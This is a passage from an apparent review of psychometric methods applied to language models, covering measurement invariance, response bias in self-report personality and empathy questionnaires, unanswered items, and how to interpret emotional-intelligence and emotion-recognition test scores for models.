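Researchers can estimate item parameters from people's answers instead of from a handful of models, then check how well a single model's answers fit. If the model gets hard stories right but fails easy ones that mention the body, its pattern of answers would be surprising in a person of the same overall ability. That would be a reason to investigate those stories, although it wouldn't identify the cause.

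Researchers can't assume that test items calibrated on people will suit models, or the reverse. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares models' answers with a benchmark calibrated on people, but doesn't establish invariance. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models often preserve much of the human ordering of items from easy to hard, though this varies widely between subjects and tests. Even a perfect match wouldn't establish invariance, because the order can stay the same when every item is harder for models or when the items differ less in difficulty.

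### What is a population of models?

Among people, factor analysis describes how individuals differ from each other. For language models, researchers first have to decide what counts as an individual.

Researchers could treat each run of one model as a respondent, as Zeinfeld and colleagues did when they called the runs "artificial students". But repeated runs mainly show how consistent that one model is, and statistical tests that treat the runs as independent will overstate the evidence about chatbots in general.

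Another option is to give one model many roles, as in the Lithuanian study. The answers then vary more, but much of the variation comes from the role descriptions in the prompts, and the answers may still not resemble those of a human sample. In that study, a simple classifier distinguished the models' answer sheets from the employees' almost perfectly.

Treating each model as one respondent seems closest to human testing, but models are related to each other in ways that randomly sampled people aren't. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, and only 50 combinations of original family and size. Kearns found that much of what looks like a capability in benchmark scores is a proxy for model size. Scores on six empathy stories might therefore correlate among people because some people understand feelings better, but among models because larger models do better at everything.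 The test would then pass the configural step in both groups for different reasons.

The population of models also changes quickly. When Paquin and Jain estimated the questions' difficulty separately from two random halves of their models, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. The correlation was only 0.83 when they compared estimates from 99 early models, such as Llama 2, with estimates from 606 more recent ones. A test that is invariant between people and one generation of models may not be invariant between people and the next.

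### Does invariance have to hold?

Researchers who compare cultures disagree about how much invariance they need. *GYROval* describes a dispute over an index of emancipative values, which covers attitudes to personal freedom and equality. Sokolov showed that the index isn't invariant across countries, except for the part on "pro-choice" attitudes. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. Meuleman and colleagues reply that violating the invariance assumption distorts the conclusions.

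Welzel's position has some merit. A scale with a maximum score can produce a violation even if both groups understand the items in the same way. If nearly every language model gets 10 out of 10 on a story, the marks hardly vary and the estimated loading is close to zero, however much empathy the story requires. Small violations may also be harmless. If the intercepts of the two bodily stories had differed by 0.1 instead of 1.5, the averages would have differed by only 0.03 points.

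But with a difference of 1.5, ignoring the violation produced a deficit of half a point where none existed, which supports Meuleman and colleagues. Researchers can report the estimated difference with and without the suspect intercepts freed, to show how much it depends on assuming those intercepts are equal. How much invariance they need also depends on the claim. Ranking language models against each other requires the test to work the same way across models, even if it works differently for people.

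The failure of the values index across countries also means that "people" may not be a single reference group. A story's intercept could differ as much between Lithuanians and Americans as between either group and a language model. Researchers studying a model's empathy should therefore specify which people they compare it with, and test whether the items work the same way among them.

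## Self-report questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have given language models questionnaires on personality, values, well-being and empathy. Personality tests are the best studied, and they usually measure the "Big Five" traits, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Empathy questionnaires also ask for ratings of statements, so they share many of the problems researchers have found with personality tests.

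*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken a 50-item personality test online. Such tests include reversed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted", but the models often agreed with both. On the paper's measure of this tendency, a consistent respondent scores about 0 and one that strongly agrees with everything scores 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. About 11% of people scored higher than GPT-4, so its score alone wouldn't be unusual for a person.

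In a second experiment, the models answered a 60-item test in the roles of 100 fictional people. When real people take this test, the items for each of the five traits vary together and are largely separate from the items for the other four. No model's answers had this five-factor structure. Cronbach's alpha still ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, which researchers normally consider acceptable to high.

By the time the paper was formally published in 2025, the models it tested were out of date. Several studies from 2026 tested newer models and tried to find out what their answers reflect.

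### Separating response bias from the trait

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, developed a test that compares ordinary items with reversed ones. They assume that an answer depends on the respondent's trait, a response bias towards one end of the scale, and random error. Averaging over many items removes most of the error. On a scale from 1 to 5, this leaves:

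average on ordinary items = trait + bias

average on reversed items = 6 − trait + bias

For example, a person with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias averages 4 on items like "I worry about things" and 2 on items like "I keep my cool". A model with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both.

Differences in the trait therefore push the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias push them in the same direction. Across a group of respondents, the covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If trait and bias are independent, each average has a variance equal to the sum of the two. Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation, *ρ*:

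*ρ* = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

Rearranging this gives the share of the variation that comes from bias, which is (1 + *ρ*) / 2.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which means bias accounted for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation among people and 81–90% among models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations among the remaining models were still positive, at 0.55 to 0.74.

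More capable models were somewhat less biased. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about the same bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias declined only slightly with size. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so a general eagerness to please users doesn't explain the pattern.

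Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues analysed 29 instruments, including scales and tasks on risk-taking. When nearly all the items pointed the same way, alpha for the models' answers was between 0.85 and 0.96, but when about half were reversed, the items hardly correlated with one another.

Suppose an empathy questionnaire has ten statements rated from 1 to 5, and agreeing with any of them indicates empathy. A model with an average level of empathy, 3, that rates every statement one point too low will answer 2 each time and appear consistently unempathetic. If five of the statements were reversed, so that agreeing indicated a lack of empathy, the same answers would give an average score of 3.

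The percentages describe differences between models, so a tendency that all models share, such as describing themselves as kind, adds nothing to either variance. The method also can't distinguish a habit of disagreeing from a consistent denial of feelings. A respondent that has no feelings should disagree with both "I often feel tense" and "I often feel relaxed", and the equations would count this as bias. Such denials can't fully explain the pattern, though, because some models lean towards agreeing, and because the pattern also appeared in tasks that only required choosing between two lotteries.

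### Rewording the items

Many questionnaire items make little sense for a language model. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around". A model has no belongings, so disagreeing with the second statement doesn't show that it is tidy.

A later study, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn et al., 2026), examined the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires, meaning how relevant the items are to the trait in the respondents being tested and how well they cover it. The original items weren't adequate for language models, but items adapted for models could be. Zierahn and colleagues then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

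Adapting the items didn't reproduce the trait structure found in humans. Four of the five traits correlated so strongly (at least 0.92) that they were effectively one. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, suggested that it shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. If the answers mostly reflect how strongly a model has learned to sound like a good assistant, scores on several desirable traits would rise and fall together.

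Rewording can also change what an empathy item measures. A researcher could replace a statement about almost feeling another person's pain with "I change my tone when a user seems upset", which a model could answer accurately without having feelings. But the new item is about behaviour, so it avoids the missing experience by dropping affective empathy, which is part of the construct.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that tests of sexism, racism and morality can't be used on models without adaptation. Adaptation may be necessary, but the results from the 244 models show that it isn't enough.

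### Experiential self-attribution

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for patterns across many questionnaires. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time, and reduced each model's answers on each questionnaire to a single score. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

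One component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the next explained 12.0%. The first was closely related to questionnaires on mindfulness, emotion regulation and the need for definite answers. It correlated at 0.946 with the score for the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, Davis's empathy questionnaire. The two therefore share about 89% of their variance, so this empathy score adds little information about a model beyond what the first component provides.

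However, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated this score by weighting each answer according to how the models' answers varied together, rather than using the usual empathy score. The direction of the resulting scale is arbitrary, so the correlation doesn't show that models at one end are more empathetic.

The researchers argue that the component partly reflects experiential self-attribution, which is how readily a model endorses statements that it has feelings, sensations or an inner life. Items close in meaning to words such as "nausea", "trembling" and "grief" tended to correlate more positively with the component. However, this analysis explained only about 7% of the differences between items.

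When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance of their answers fell by about 61%. It fell especially sharply for some items about inner experience. For a statement about almost feeling the pain of someone close, the variance was 13 times as high without this instruction. This suggests that models agree fairly well on what people feel and disagree on whether to claim such feelings themselves. But the variance also fell sharply for an item about persisting until a task is finished, which doesn't require any particular feeling.

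Social desirability is a rival explanation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes it as choosing the answers that a respondent thinks others prefer, and links it in models to training that makes them helpful and inoffensive. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study, three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties, including how much each item concerned inner life and how well agreeing with it would reflect on the respondent. The researchers used these ratings to predict each item's correlation with the component. The standardized coefficients were 0.23 for inner-life content and −0.41 for social desirability.

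Both therefore seem to matter, and social desirability may matter more. At one end of the component, models tend to claim more inner experience and to endorse less flattering statements, such as being overwhelmed by emotion when upset. The six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation between items. None measured a general tendency to agree, so the response bias Meyer and colleagues found may account for some of the rest.

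The raters barely agreed on how much each item depended on a specifically human body, life history, relationship or institution, which is important for identifying missing experiences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.098 for this property and 0.645 for inner-life content, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The written instructions may partly explain the low agreement. They classified friendship as specifically human but not emotion in general, which makes it unclear how to rate a statement about feeling sad for a friend.

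Attributing a low score to a missing experience requires marking the experience-dependent items in advance. These raters couldn't do a similar task consistently, even after a training session. Their ratings of human-world dependence were almost unrelated to the component, but such inconsistent ratings could easily hide a real relationship.

The origin of the component is also unclear. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may train models to be agreeable while discouraging them from presenting themselves as human. But models from the same company can have very different scores. GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. The highest score was 8.05. The researchers therefore doubt that companies are deliberately training models to have a particular score on the component.

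### Items that models don't answer

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) analysed unanswered questionnaire items, which researchers often discard as missing data. They gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. The instructions told the models to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. If a model gave no valid answer, the researchers repeated the item, for up to five attempts in total, and counted it as unanswered only if every attempt failed.

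By this standard, 13.3% of the items went unanswered. The rate varied widely by subject.

| What the items measure | Unanswered |
|---|---|
| Extraversion (test of Jungian personality types) | 35.6% |
| Emotional stability | 27.4% |
| Loyalty as a moral concern | 26.7% |
| Extraversion (Big Five test) | 24.9% |
| Conscientiousness | 22.0% |
| Purity as a moral concern | 21.7% |
| Support for dominance of some groups over others | Under 3.4% |
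| Sadistic impulses | Under 3.4% |

Shao and colleagues suggest that models leave items unanswered more often when the items ask them to describe their own character, emotions or social identity. This fits the idea that some items presuppose experiences that models lack. Yet the models nearly always answered a scale of sadistic impulses, which also presupposes feelings because it asks about taking pleasure in hurting others. A likely reason is that "no" is both accurate for a system without feelings and socially desirable. By contrast, neither end of an emotional stability scale fits such a system.

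None of the models has a body, so a missing body can't explain why the share of unanswered items differs between languages and between models. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Kimi-K2 left 34.1% unanswered in English and 6.5% in Chinese. Gemini-2.5-Flash left 16.8% unanswered, while the related Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite left 1.9%. Unanswered items also include refusals and replies in the wrong format, so they aren't a direct count of the items a model treats as inapplicable.

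A computer program given only the list of unanswered items could still identify which of the nine models had completed a questionnaire in roughly 67–78% of cases, compared with 11% by chance. The retry rule probably makes the models look more willing to answer than they are, because a model that declined four times and then gave a number counted as having answered.

Plisiecki and colleagues didn't offer their models an "N/A" option. About 7% of requests produced no usable number under the ordinary prompt, compared with 3% when the models simulated a typical human. The items were the same under both prompts, so some of the missing answers depended on whom the model was supposed to describe.

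None of Shao and colleagues' questionnaires measured empathy, but the way researchers handle missing answers could change an empathy score considerably. Suppose a questionnaire has five items about helping people and five about feelings. A model rates itself 4 on each item about helping and answers "N/A" to the rest. Averaging the valid answers, as Shao and colleagues do, gives a score of 4. If the instructions require a number and the model answers 1 to each item about feelings, its score is 2.5, and it would look fairly cold instead of warm.

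### The case for using the questionnaires

Some researchers think questionnaires written for people can be useful for models. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, argue that models acquire something like personalities and values from text written by many people. They use the word "traits" metaphorically, but they expect these traits to influence what models do in practice.

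Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) found in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* that personality scores were reliable and valid for some models under particular prompts. The evidence was stronger for larger models and instruction-tuned ones. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025, and the study covered 18 models, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*. The researchers could also change a model's personality by prompting it. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García argues that regulators need a valid way to measure such effects before they can write sensible rules about them.

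These results seem to contradict those of Sühr and colleagues, who offer two possible explanations. The 300-item questionnaire used by Serapio-García and colleagues may work better than the 60-item one, partly because longer tests tend to be more reliable. Or Google's PaLM models may have been better at simulating a range of human personalities. Response bias is also less likely to explain high reliability on the 300-item test, since 40–60% of its items for each trait are reversed.

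The studies also compare different things. Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, each in its default state. Serapio-García and colleagues asked a model to play many people. One of these, quoted in Discover Magazine's *How to Measure The Personality of Your AI System*, loves mushroom ravioli, never met their father and works in an animal shelter. A model may portray outgoing and shy people consistently even if its answers in its default state mostly reflect response bias.

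Later work supports the claim that models can simulate respondents well. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports on models trained for this purpose. On a 60-item personality test that wasn't in their training data, the factor structure of their answers had an average similarity of about 0.80 to that of people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

But consistent role-play doesn't necessarily predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), 11 models answered a Big Five test in different roles. Their average alphas, between 0.79 and 0.86, were as high as people's, yet the scores correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07. The paper attributes the weak correlation to a mismatch between the Big Five and the tasks, so another questionnaire might predict behaviour better. According to the review in *LLMs Aren't Human*, several studies found that prompting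 a model to adopt a personality changes its writing or its willingness to take risks, while others found that self-reported traits don't consistently predict honesty or sycophancy.

Familiarity with the tests may also make models look more consistent. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examines whether models had memorised the items of well-known questionnaires, knew the scoring rules and could aim for a particular score. It concludes that most models had been exposed to the questionnaires. This might help explain why Meyer and colleagues found less response bias on personality tests than on the presumably less familiar risk scales.

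Serapio-García and colleagues' method seems useful for checking whether a prompt has given a model the intended character. A high empathy score obtained this way shows that the model can fill in the questionnaire as a caring person would, but not that it cares or would notice when a user is upset.

### Three models with the same low score

Suppose a model averages 2 out of 5 on an empathy questionnaire made up entirely of "I feel" statements, none of them reverse-scored. The model also answers 2 to statements about punctuality, politics and indifference to others, which is the opposite of empathy. Its empathy score reflects a response bias, so it is not evidence of a missing capacity or a missing experience.

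The second model disagrees only with claims to have feelings. When asked how a typical person would answer, it gives much the same ratings as people do, so it knows how people respond to others' distress but doesn't attribute such responses to itself. If its denials are accurate, it lacks affective empathy. But the denials are weak evidence, because further training could lead a model to claim or deny feelings whether or not it has any.

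The third model has no general tendency to disagree, but it also predicts that a typical person would be unmoved by a friend's grief. Neither response bias nor a refusal to claim feelings explains that mistake. The model may lack knowledge of how grief affects people, which would be a reason to test its cognitive empathy with stories that have correct answers.

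## Empathy and emotion recognition

Stories with correct answers test whether a model can work out what someone feels, but people usually expect more from empathy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Mark Davis, who wrote the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, and his coauthors want researchers to name the part of empathy they mean instead of making claims about "empathy" in general. Perspective taking is forming an idea of what another person thinks or feels. Vicarious affect is having a similar emotion because someone else has it. Compassion is concern for the person and a wish to relieve their suffering.

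When Rosa is grieving, a friend may recognize her grief, share it and care enough to want to help. A fraudster who targets the bereaved may be very good at recognizing what they feel without sharing it or caring about it.

### Where experience is part of the capacity

People usually learn from experience how to work out what others feel, but studies of people who can't feel pain or move their faces suggest that such experience isn't part of the capacity itself.

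Sharing a feeling requires having one, so no change to the test would help a system without feelings.

Caring is harder to classify. It can mean a warm or worried feeling, which involves experience, or a lasting motivation to help, as in a surgeon who feels little during an operation but still puts the patient's interests first. Whether a system has that motivation depends on what it does when helping conflicts with its other aims, which a questionnaire can't show.

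AI researchers don't use the term "affective empathy" consistently. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as generating a response that suits the other person's emotional state. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) adopts a definition of it as the ability to understand emotions, which most psychologists would call cognitive empathy. A model could have affective empathy in either sense without feeling anything.

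### Can AI empathise in principle?

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that no AI system could provide the empathy that patients need from doctors and nurses. They accept that AI may become good at working out emotions. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Patients reveal more, follow treatment better and cope better with bad news when they sense that a clinician is emotionally engaged with them.
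2. This engagement means imagining how a situation feels to this particular patient, guided by emotional resonance and not by inference.
3. AI can only infer what patients feel, by applying representations and rules to data.
4. A substitute that behaved in the same way would also fail, because AI has no intention to help and so could help only by accident.
5. AI therefore can't provide clinical empathy, and calling a simulation "empathy" misleads patients and lowers what they expect from people.

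The studies behind step 1 are about what patients perceive in human clinicians. They give a reason to doubt that a chatbot would have the same benefits, but only a trial with patients could show whether it does. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) adds that the need varies with the use. Feeling truly cared for seems to matter more in therapy and long-term illness than in many other kinds of medical help.

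For step 2, Montemayor and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that people don't conclude that they are sad from noticing that their head is hanging, and don't usually understand a friend's sadness by comparing the friend's posture with their own. This is plausible as a description of people, but it doesn't rule out reaching the same understanding by inference, unless resonance is part of what "empathy" means.

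Step 4 seems the weakest. A smoke alarm doesn't intend to save anyone, but it isn't luck that it goes off in fires. A system trained to follow a patient's changes of mood could likewise be reliable because of that training. Montemayor and colleagues have a stronger argument if they mean that a system without concern for the patient may stop helping when its training rewards something else.

They also say that their argument doesn't depend on qualia, the felt qualities of experience. The person receiving empathy needs to feel something, but the person giving it may not need to. On this account, AI lacks motivation and attention directed at the patient. This is in tension with their claim that empathy is rooted in biological experiences such as resonance. If the giver needs no felt experience, lacking it doesn't rule AI out.

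Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, observes that people like AI's empathic messages until they learn that an AI wrote them. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote her two explanations and dispute both. One is that people who know a machine wrote the words can't sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. Tagesson and Stenseke reply that a parent's empathy is valuable whatever the child believes about it, and that beliefs can change. In an experiment they cite, people led to think that a chatbot had caring motives found it more empathetic. This shows that perceptions can change, but not that the new perception was accurate.

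Perry's other explanation is that human empathy takes time and effort, so receiving it shows that the recipient matters. Tagesson and Stenseke point to a study in which people became more empathic, and more willing to hug a member of another group, after learning that empathy is unlimited. They doubt that anyone would value such a hug less. But the person hugging still chose whom to hug, whereas a chatbot answers everyone. Tagesson and Stenseke themselves suggest an algorithm devoted to a single user, and they concede that AI may never be able to share feelings.

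Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, leaving aside whether AI can empathise. They note that ChatGPT doesn't tire and, in their informal tests, didn't favour one group over another. They also warn that tireless validation could encourage harmful behaviour or make ordinary human sympathy seem inadequate. In a well-known study, health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to patients as more empathetic than doctors' answers, but the raters weren't the patients.

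Later evidence partly supports both sides. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes nine studies with over 6,000 participants, who found identical replies more supportive and caring when they believed a person had written them. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review whose authors include Inzlicht and Perry, concludes that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, rate it lower when they think it comes from AI, and still prefer empathy from humans. These ratings measure how a message affects its reader, so they don't show whether the writer worked out the reader's feelings, shared them or cared about them.

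### Emotional intelligence tests

Performance tests are better evidence of whether a model can work out what someone feels. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

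| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | Experts' judgments | 52% | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Choose the emotion a situation would cause, or the cause of an emotion | Appraisal theory, which links emotions to how people evaluate events | 60% | 78% |
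| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Choose the two emotions a character feels in a longer story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Regulation) | Choose the two thoughts you would have in an upsetting situation at work | Which ways of regulating emotion count as adaptive | 56% | 86% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Management) | Choose what you would do about another person's emotion at work | Conflict management theory | 45% | 75% |

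The knowledge test is closest to Rosa's story. Its characters have faster heartbeats and urges to sing or jump, and the models still did well. But the test's stories also include other clues, such as what the character thinks and does, so a model might answer correctly without using the bodily clues.

A respondent can pass the regulation test without being able to regulate their own emotions. In one item, the respondent has just finished an important project when their boss complains about neglected work. A good answer is to think of the client's praise. A person can know this and still brood all evening, and a model may have no irritation to regulate. The model's score of 86% is evidence that it knows which thoughts help people.

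All five answer keys depend on experts or theories, so a "correct" answer is one that agrees with them. In the management test, for instance, each of five ways of handling conflict is the correct answer to exactly four of the 20 items. Models' training data presumably includes a good deal of psychology, which could help them match such a key even where ordinary people would reasonably disagree with it.

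The size of the models' lead also depends on which people they are compared with. The human average of 52% on the emotion management test came from 112 Australian undergraduates. When Schlegel and colleagues gave a short version to 90 British and American adults, the average was 69%. The versions differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a baseline that varies this much is a poor basis for saying how far models exceed people in general.

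In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton offered an explanation for such results that doesn't require unusual insight. Averaging many people's guesses about an animal's weight cancels out individual errors, and he thinks language models do something similar with human writing. Suppose 60% of people choose the emotion scored as correct on every item. The average person then scores 60%, but someone who always gives the most popular answer scores 100%. Comparing models with both the average person and the majority answer would show how much of their lead comes from this averaging.

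#### Had the models seen the answers?

The full item lists for the first three tests in the table are online, so they may have been in the models' training data. The items of the regulation test are under copyright, so Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of them. The models' lead was 30 percentage points on that test, compared with 18 to 26 on the three with public items. This counts against memorisation as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out, since copyrighted text can also end up in training data and the tests differ in other ways.

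Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new items and answer keys for all five tests. Human raters found that 88% of the new scenarios didn't closely resemble any original. People's scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46 on average, so the new items seem to measure something similar. But ChatGPT-4 had just worked through the originals, and the researchers had corrected its mistakes. Its version of the emotion management test was also too easy, with people averaging 93%.

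Items that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 items. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the clues in similar ways. But the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the six models agreed with one another much more closely than with people (an intraclass correlation of 0.88). The averages don't show whether the items that were unexpectedly hard for models were the ones that depend on experience.

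### What a low score on the Toronto questionnaire means

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested 11 models between June and November 2024 and concluded that large models have more cognitive empathy than people but much less affective empathy. On the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, GPT-4o scored 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. Psychology students at the University of Sydney averaged 71%, so only GPT-4o was clearly ahead. The same three models got perfect scores on the Strange Stories, in which test-takers explain why characters say things that aren't literally true, but the human comparison groups were all children.

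Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (Spreng et al., 2009). Respondents rate 16 statements from 0 ("never") to 4 ("always"). Eight are reverse-scored, so "never" earns 4 points on those. The table paraphrases the statements and sorts them by the part of empathy they seem to concern.

| Statement | Part of empathy | Points for "never" |
|---|---|---|
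| I get excited when others are excited | Sharing | 0 |
| Others' misfortunes don't disturb me much | Sharing | 4 |
| Seeing someone treated with disrespect upsets me | Caring | 0 |
| The happiness of someone close leaves me unaffected | Sharing | 4 |
| I enjoy making people feel better | Caring | 0 |
| I feel tender concern for the less fortunate | Caring | 0 |
| I steer friends away from talking about their problems | Behaviour | 4 |
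| I can tell that people are sad when they don't say so | Working out | 0 |
| I am in tune with others' moods | Working out, perhaps sharing | 0 |
| I have no sympathy for people who cause their own serious illness | Caring | 4 |
| I get irritated when someone cries | Another emotion | 4 |
| I'm not really interested in how others feel | Caring | 4 |
| I have a strong urge to help people who are upset | Caring | 0 |
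| I feel little pity for people who are treated unfairly | Caring | 4 |
| I think crying from happiness is silly | Opinion | 4 |
| I feel protective when someone is being taken advantage of | Caring | 0 |

Only a few of the questionnaire's statements are strictly about sharing a feeling. A chatbot could truthfully say, for example, that it never steers people away from their problems, whether or not it feels anything.

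The groups of people averaged between 41 and 45 points out of 64. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 12.5 and Gemini 12, and five of the 11 models scored 0. Simply denying having feelings would not produce scores this low, because answering "never" to every statement earns 32 points due to the reversed items. Changing the answer to "often" for the statements about reading people's sadness and moods raises the score to 38, about three points below the average for a group of adolescents with maladaptive behaviour.

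A correctly scored 0 would mean that the model always gets irritated when someone cries and never wants to help. Even GPT-4o's 14 would mean that its average rating for the callous statements was above "sometimes". Williams and Rosman write that they followed established scoring rubrics, but they describe the total as the sum of the ratings. If they didn't reverse the eight items, a model that answered "never" throughout would score 0. If they counted refusals as zeros, a model that refused every item would also score 0. Either explanation seems more likely than five models giving the most callous answer to every item. Without reversal, even the most empathetic answers would total only 32, and the comparison with people would be meaningless.

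So the low scores don't support a conclusion about any part of empathy. Williams and Rosman attribute them to models' lack of genuine emotional experience. They may be right, but the belief that models don't feel comes from other evidence and would be just as reasonable if GPT-4o had scored 60. Answers to the Interpersonal Reactivity Index across 50 models don't support a conclusion about empathy either, because they largely reflect how readily models attribute experiences to themselves and how flattering the items are.

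The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites *Heartificial Intelligence* as evidence for a "tentative picture" of models as stronger in cognitive than affective empathy. But in that study, Williams and Rosman measured cognitive empathy with performance items and affective empathy with self-report. Even in people, scores from these two formats correlate only weakly when both are meant to measure the same thing. The gap between the models' cognitive and affective scores may therefore be partly due to the difference in format.

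### Newer models and hidden emotions

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 new items in Chinese and English. On items with a correct answer, the models averaged between 40% and 64%, well below the 81% that older models achieved on the five published tests, probably because the new items are harder. The main results don't include human scores, so they don't show whether people would do better.

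All nine models had trouble identifying emotions that a speaker hides. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models labeled the colleague's emotion as aggrieved, while the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. Many readers might hesitate between these labels, which is why a human baseline matters.

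The models averaged about 47% on items about hidden emotions in Chinese and 29% in English. On items about socially appropriate behaviour, they averaged 64% in both languages. As with unanswered questionnaire items, the lack of a body can't explain a gap between languages. Translation or the cultural assumptions behind the answer key are more plausible explanations.

Lv and colleagues also compared the models' replies in emotional conversations. GPT-5 had one of the best scores on the keyed items but came last in these comparisons in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi-K2 did much worse on the keyed items but came second in Chinese and first in English. In one conversation, a woman had cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then listed possible solutions. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, asked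 whether she had felt as if something was stuck in her chest when she forced a smile. The difference probably comes from how developers trained the models to respond.

### Reading a face and knowing the feeling

Standard face tests measure only the ability to name an emotion from a face, which is a separate skill from knowing what the emotion is like. A person blind from birth knows fear but can't recognise it in a photograph, and a program could label frightened faces correctly without ever having been afraid.

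Williams and Rosman tested three models on the SEE-48, a set of 48 images of people's eyes expressing six emotions. GPT-4o got 83% right, compared with 67% for master's students in Milan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 40% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 47%. Gemini recognised 81% of the angry expressions but only 6% of the happy ones, below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o also has no experience of smiling but recognised 94% of the happy expressions, so Gemini's failure must have another cause, such as poor image processing or a bias towards certain labels.

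The answer key to an emotion recognition test may be wrong. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence that six common emotions each have a recognisable facial expression. They found that the link was unreliable, since people scowl in only about 30% of cases of anger, and that it wasn't specific, since people also scowl when concentrating or confused. It also varied between cultures and situations. Many experiments had hidden these problems by using posed photographs and asking people to choose from a short list of emotion words.

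Suppose that 20% of people in a room are angry, and that 30% of the angry people and 10% of the others scowl. The probability that a scowling person is angry is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.08), or 43%. A test that always accepts "anger" as the correct answer for a scowl would be wrong about most of the scowling people, and would give both human and AI test-takers credit for the same mistake.

Barrett and colleagues don't claim that faces carry no information. In a large study of online videos, Cowen and colleagues (2021) found that 16 types of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. A posed photograph can also fairly test whether a respondent knows which expression people conventionally associate with anger. But a high score on such a test shows agreement with human observers, not knowledge of what the person in the photograph felt. When a model disagrees with the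 answer key, evaluators need to check the key before looking for a missing capacity or a missing experience.

### Voices and cultures

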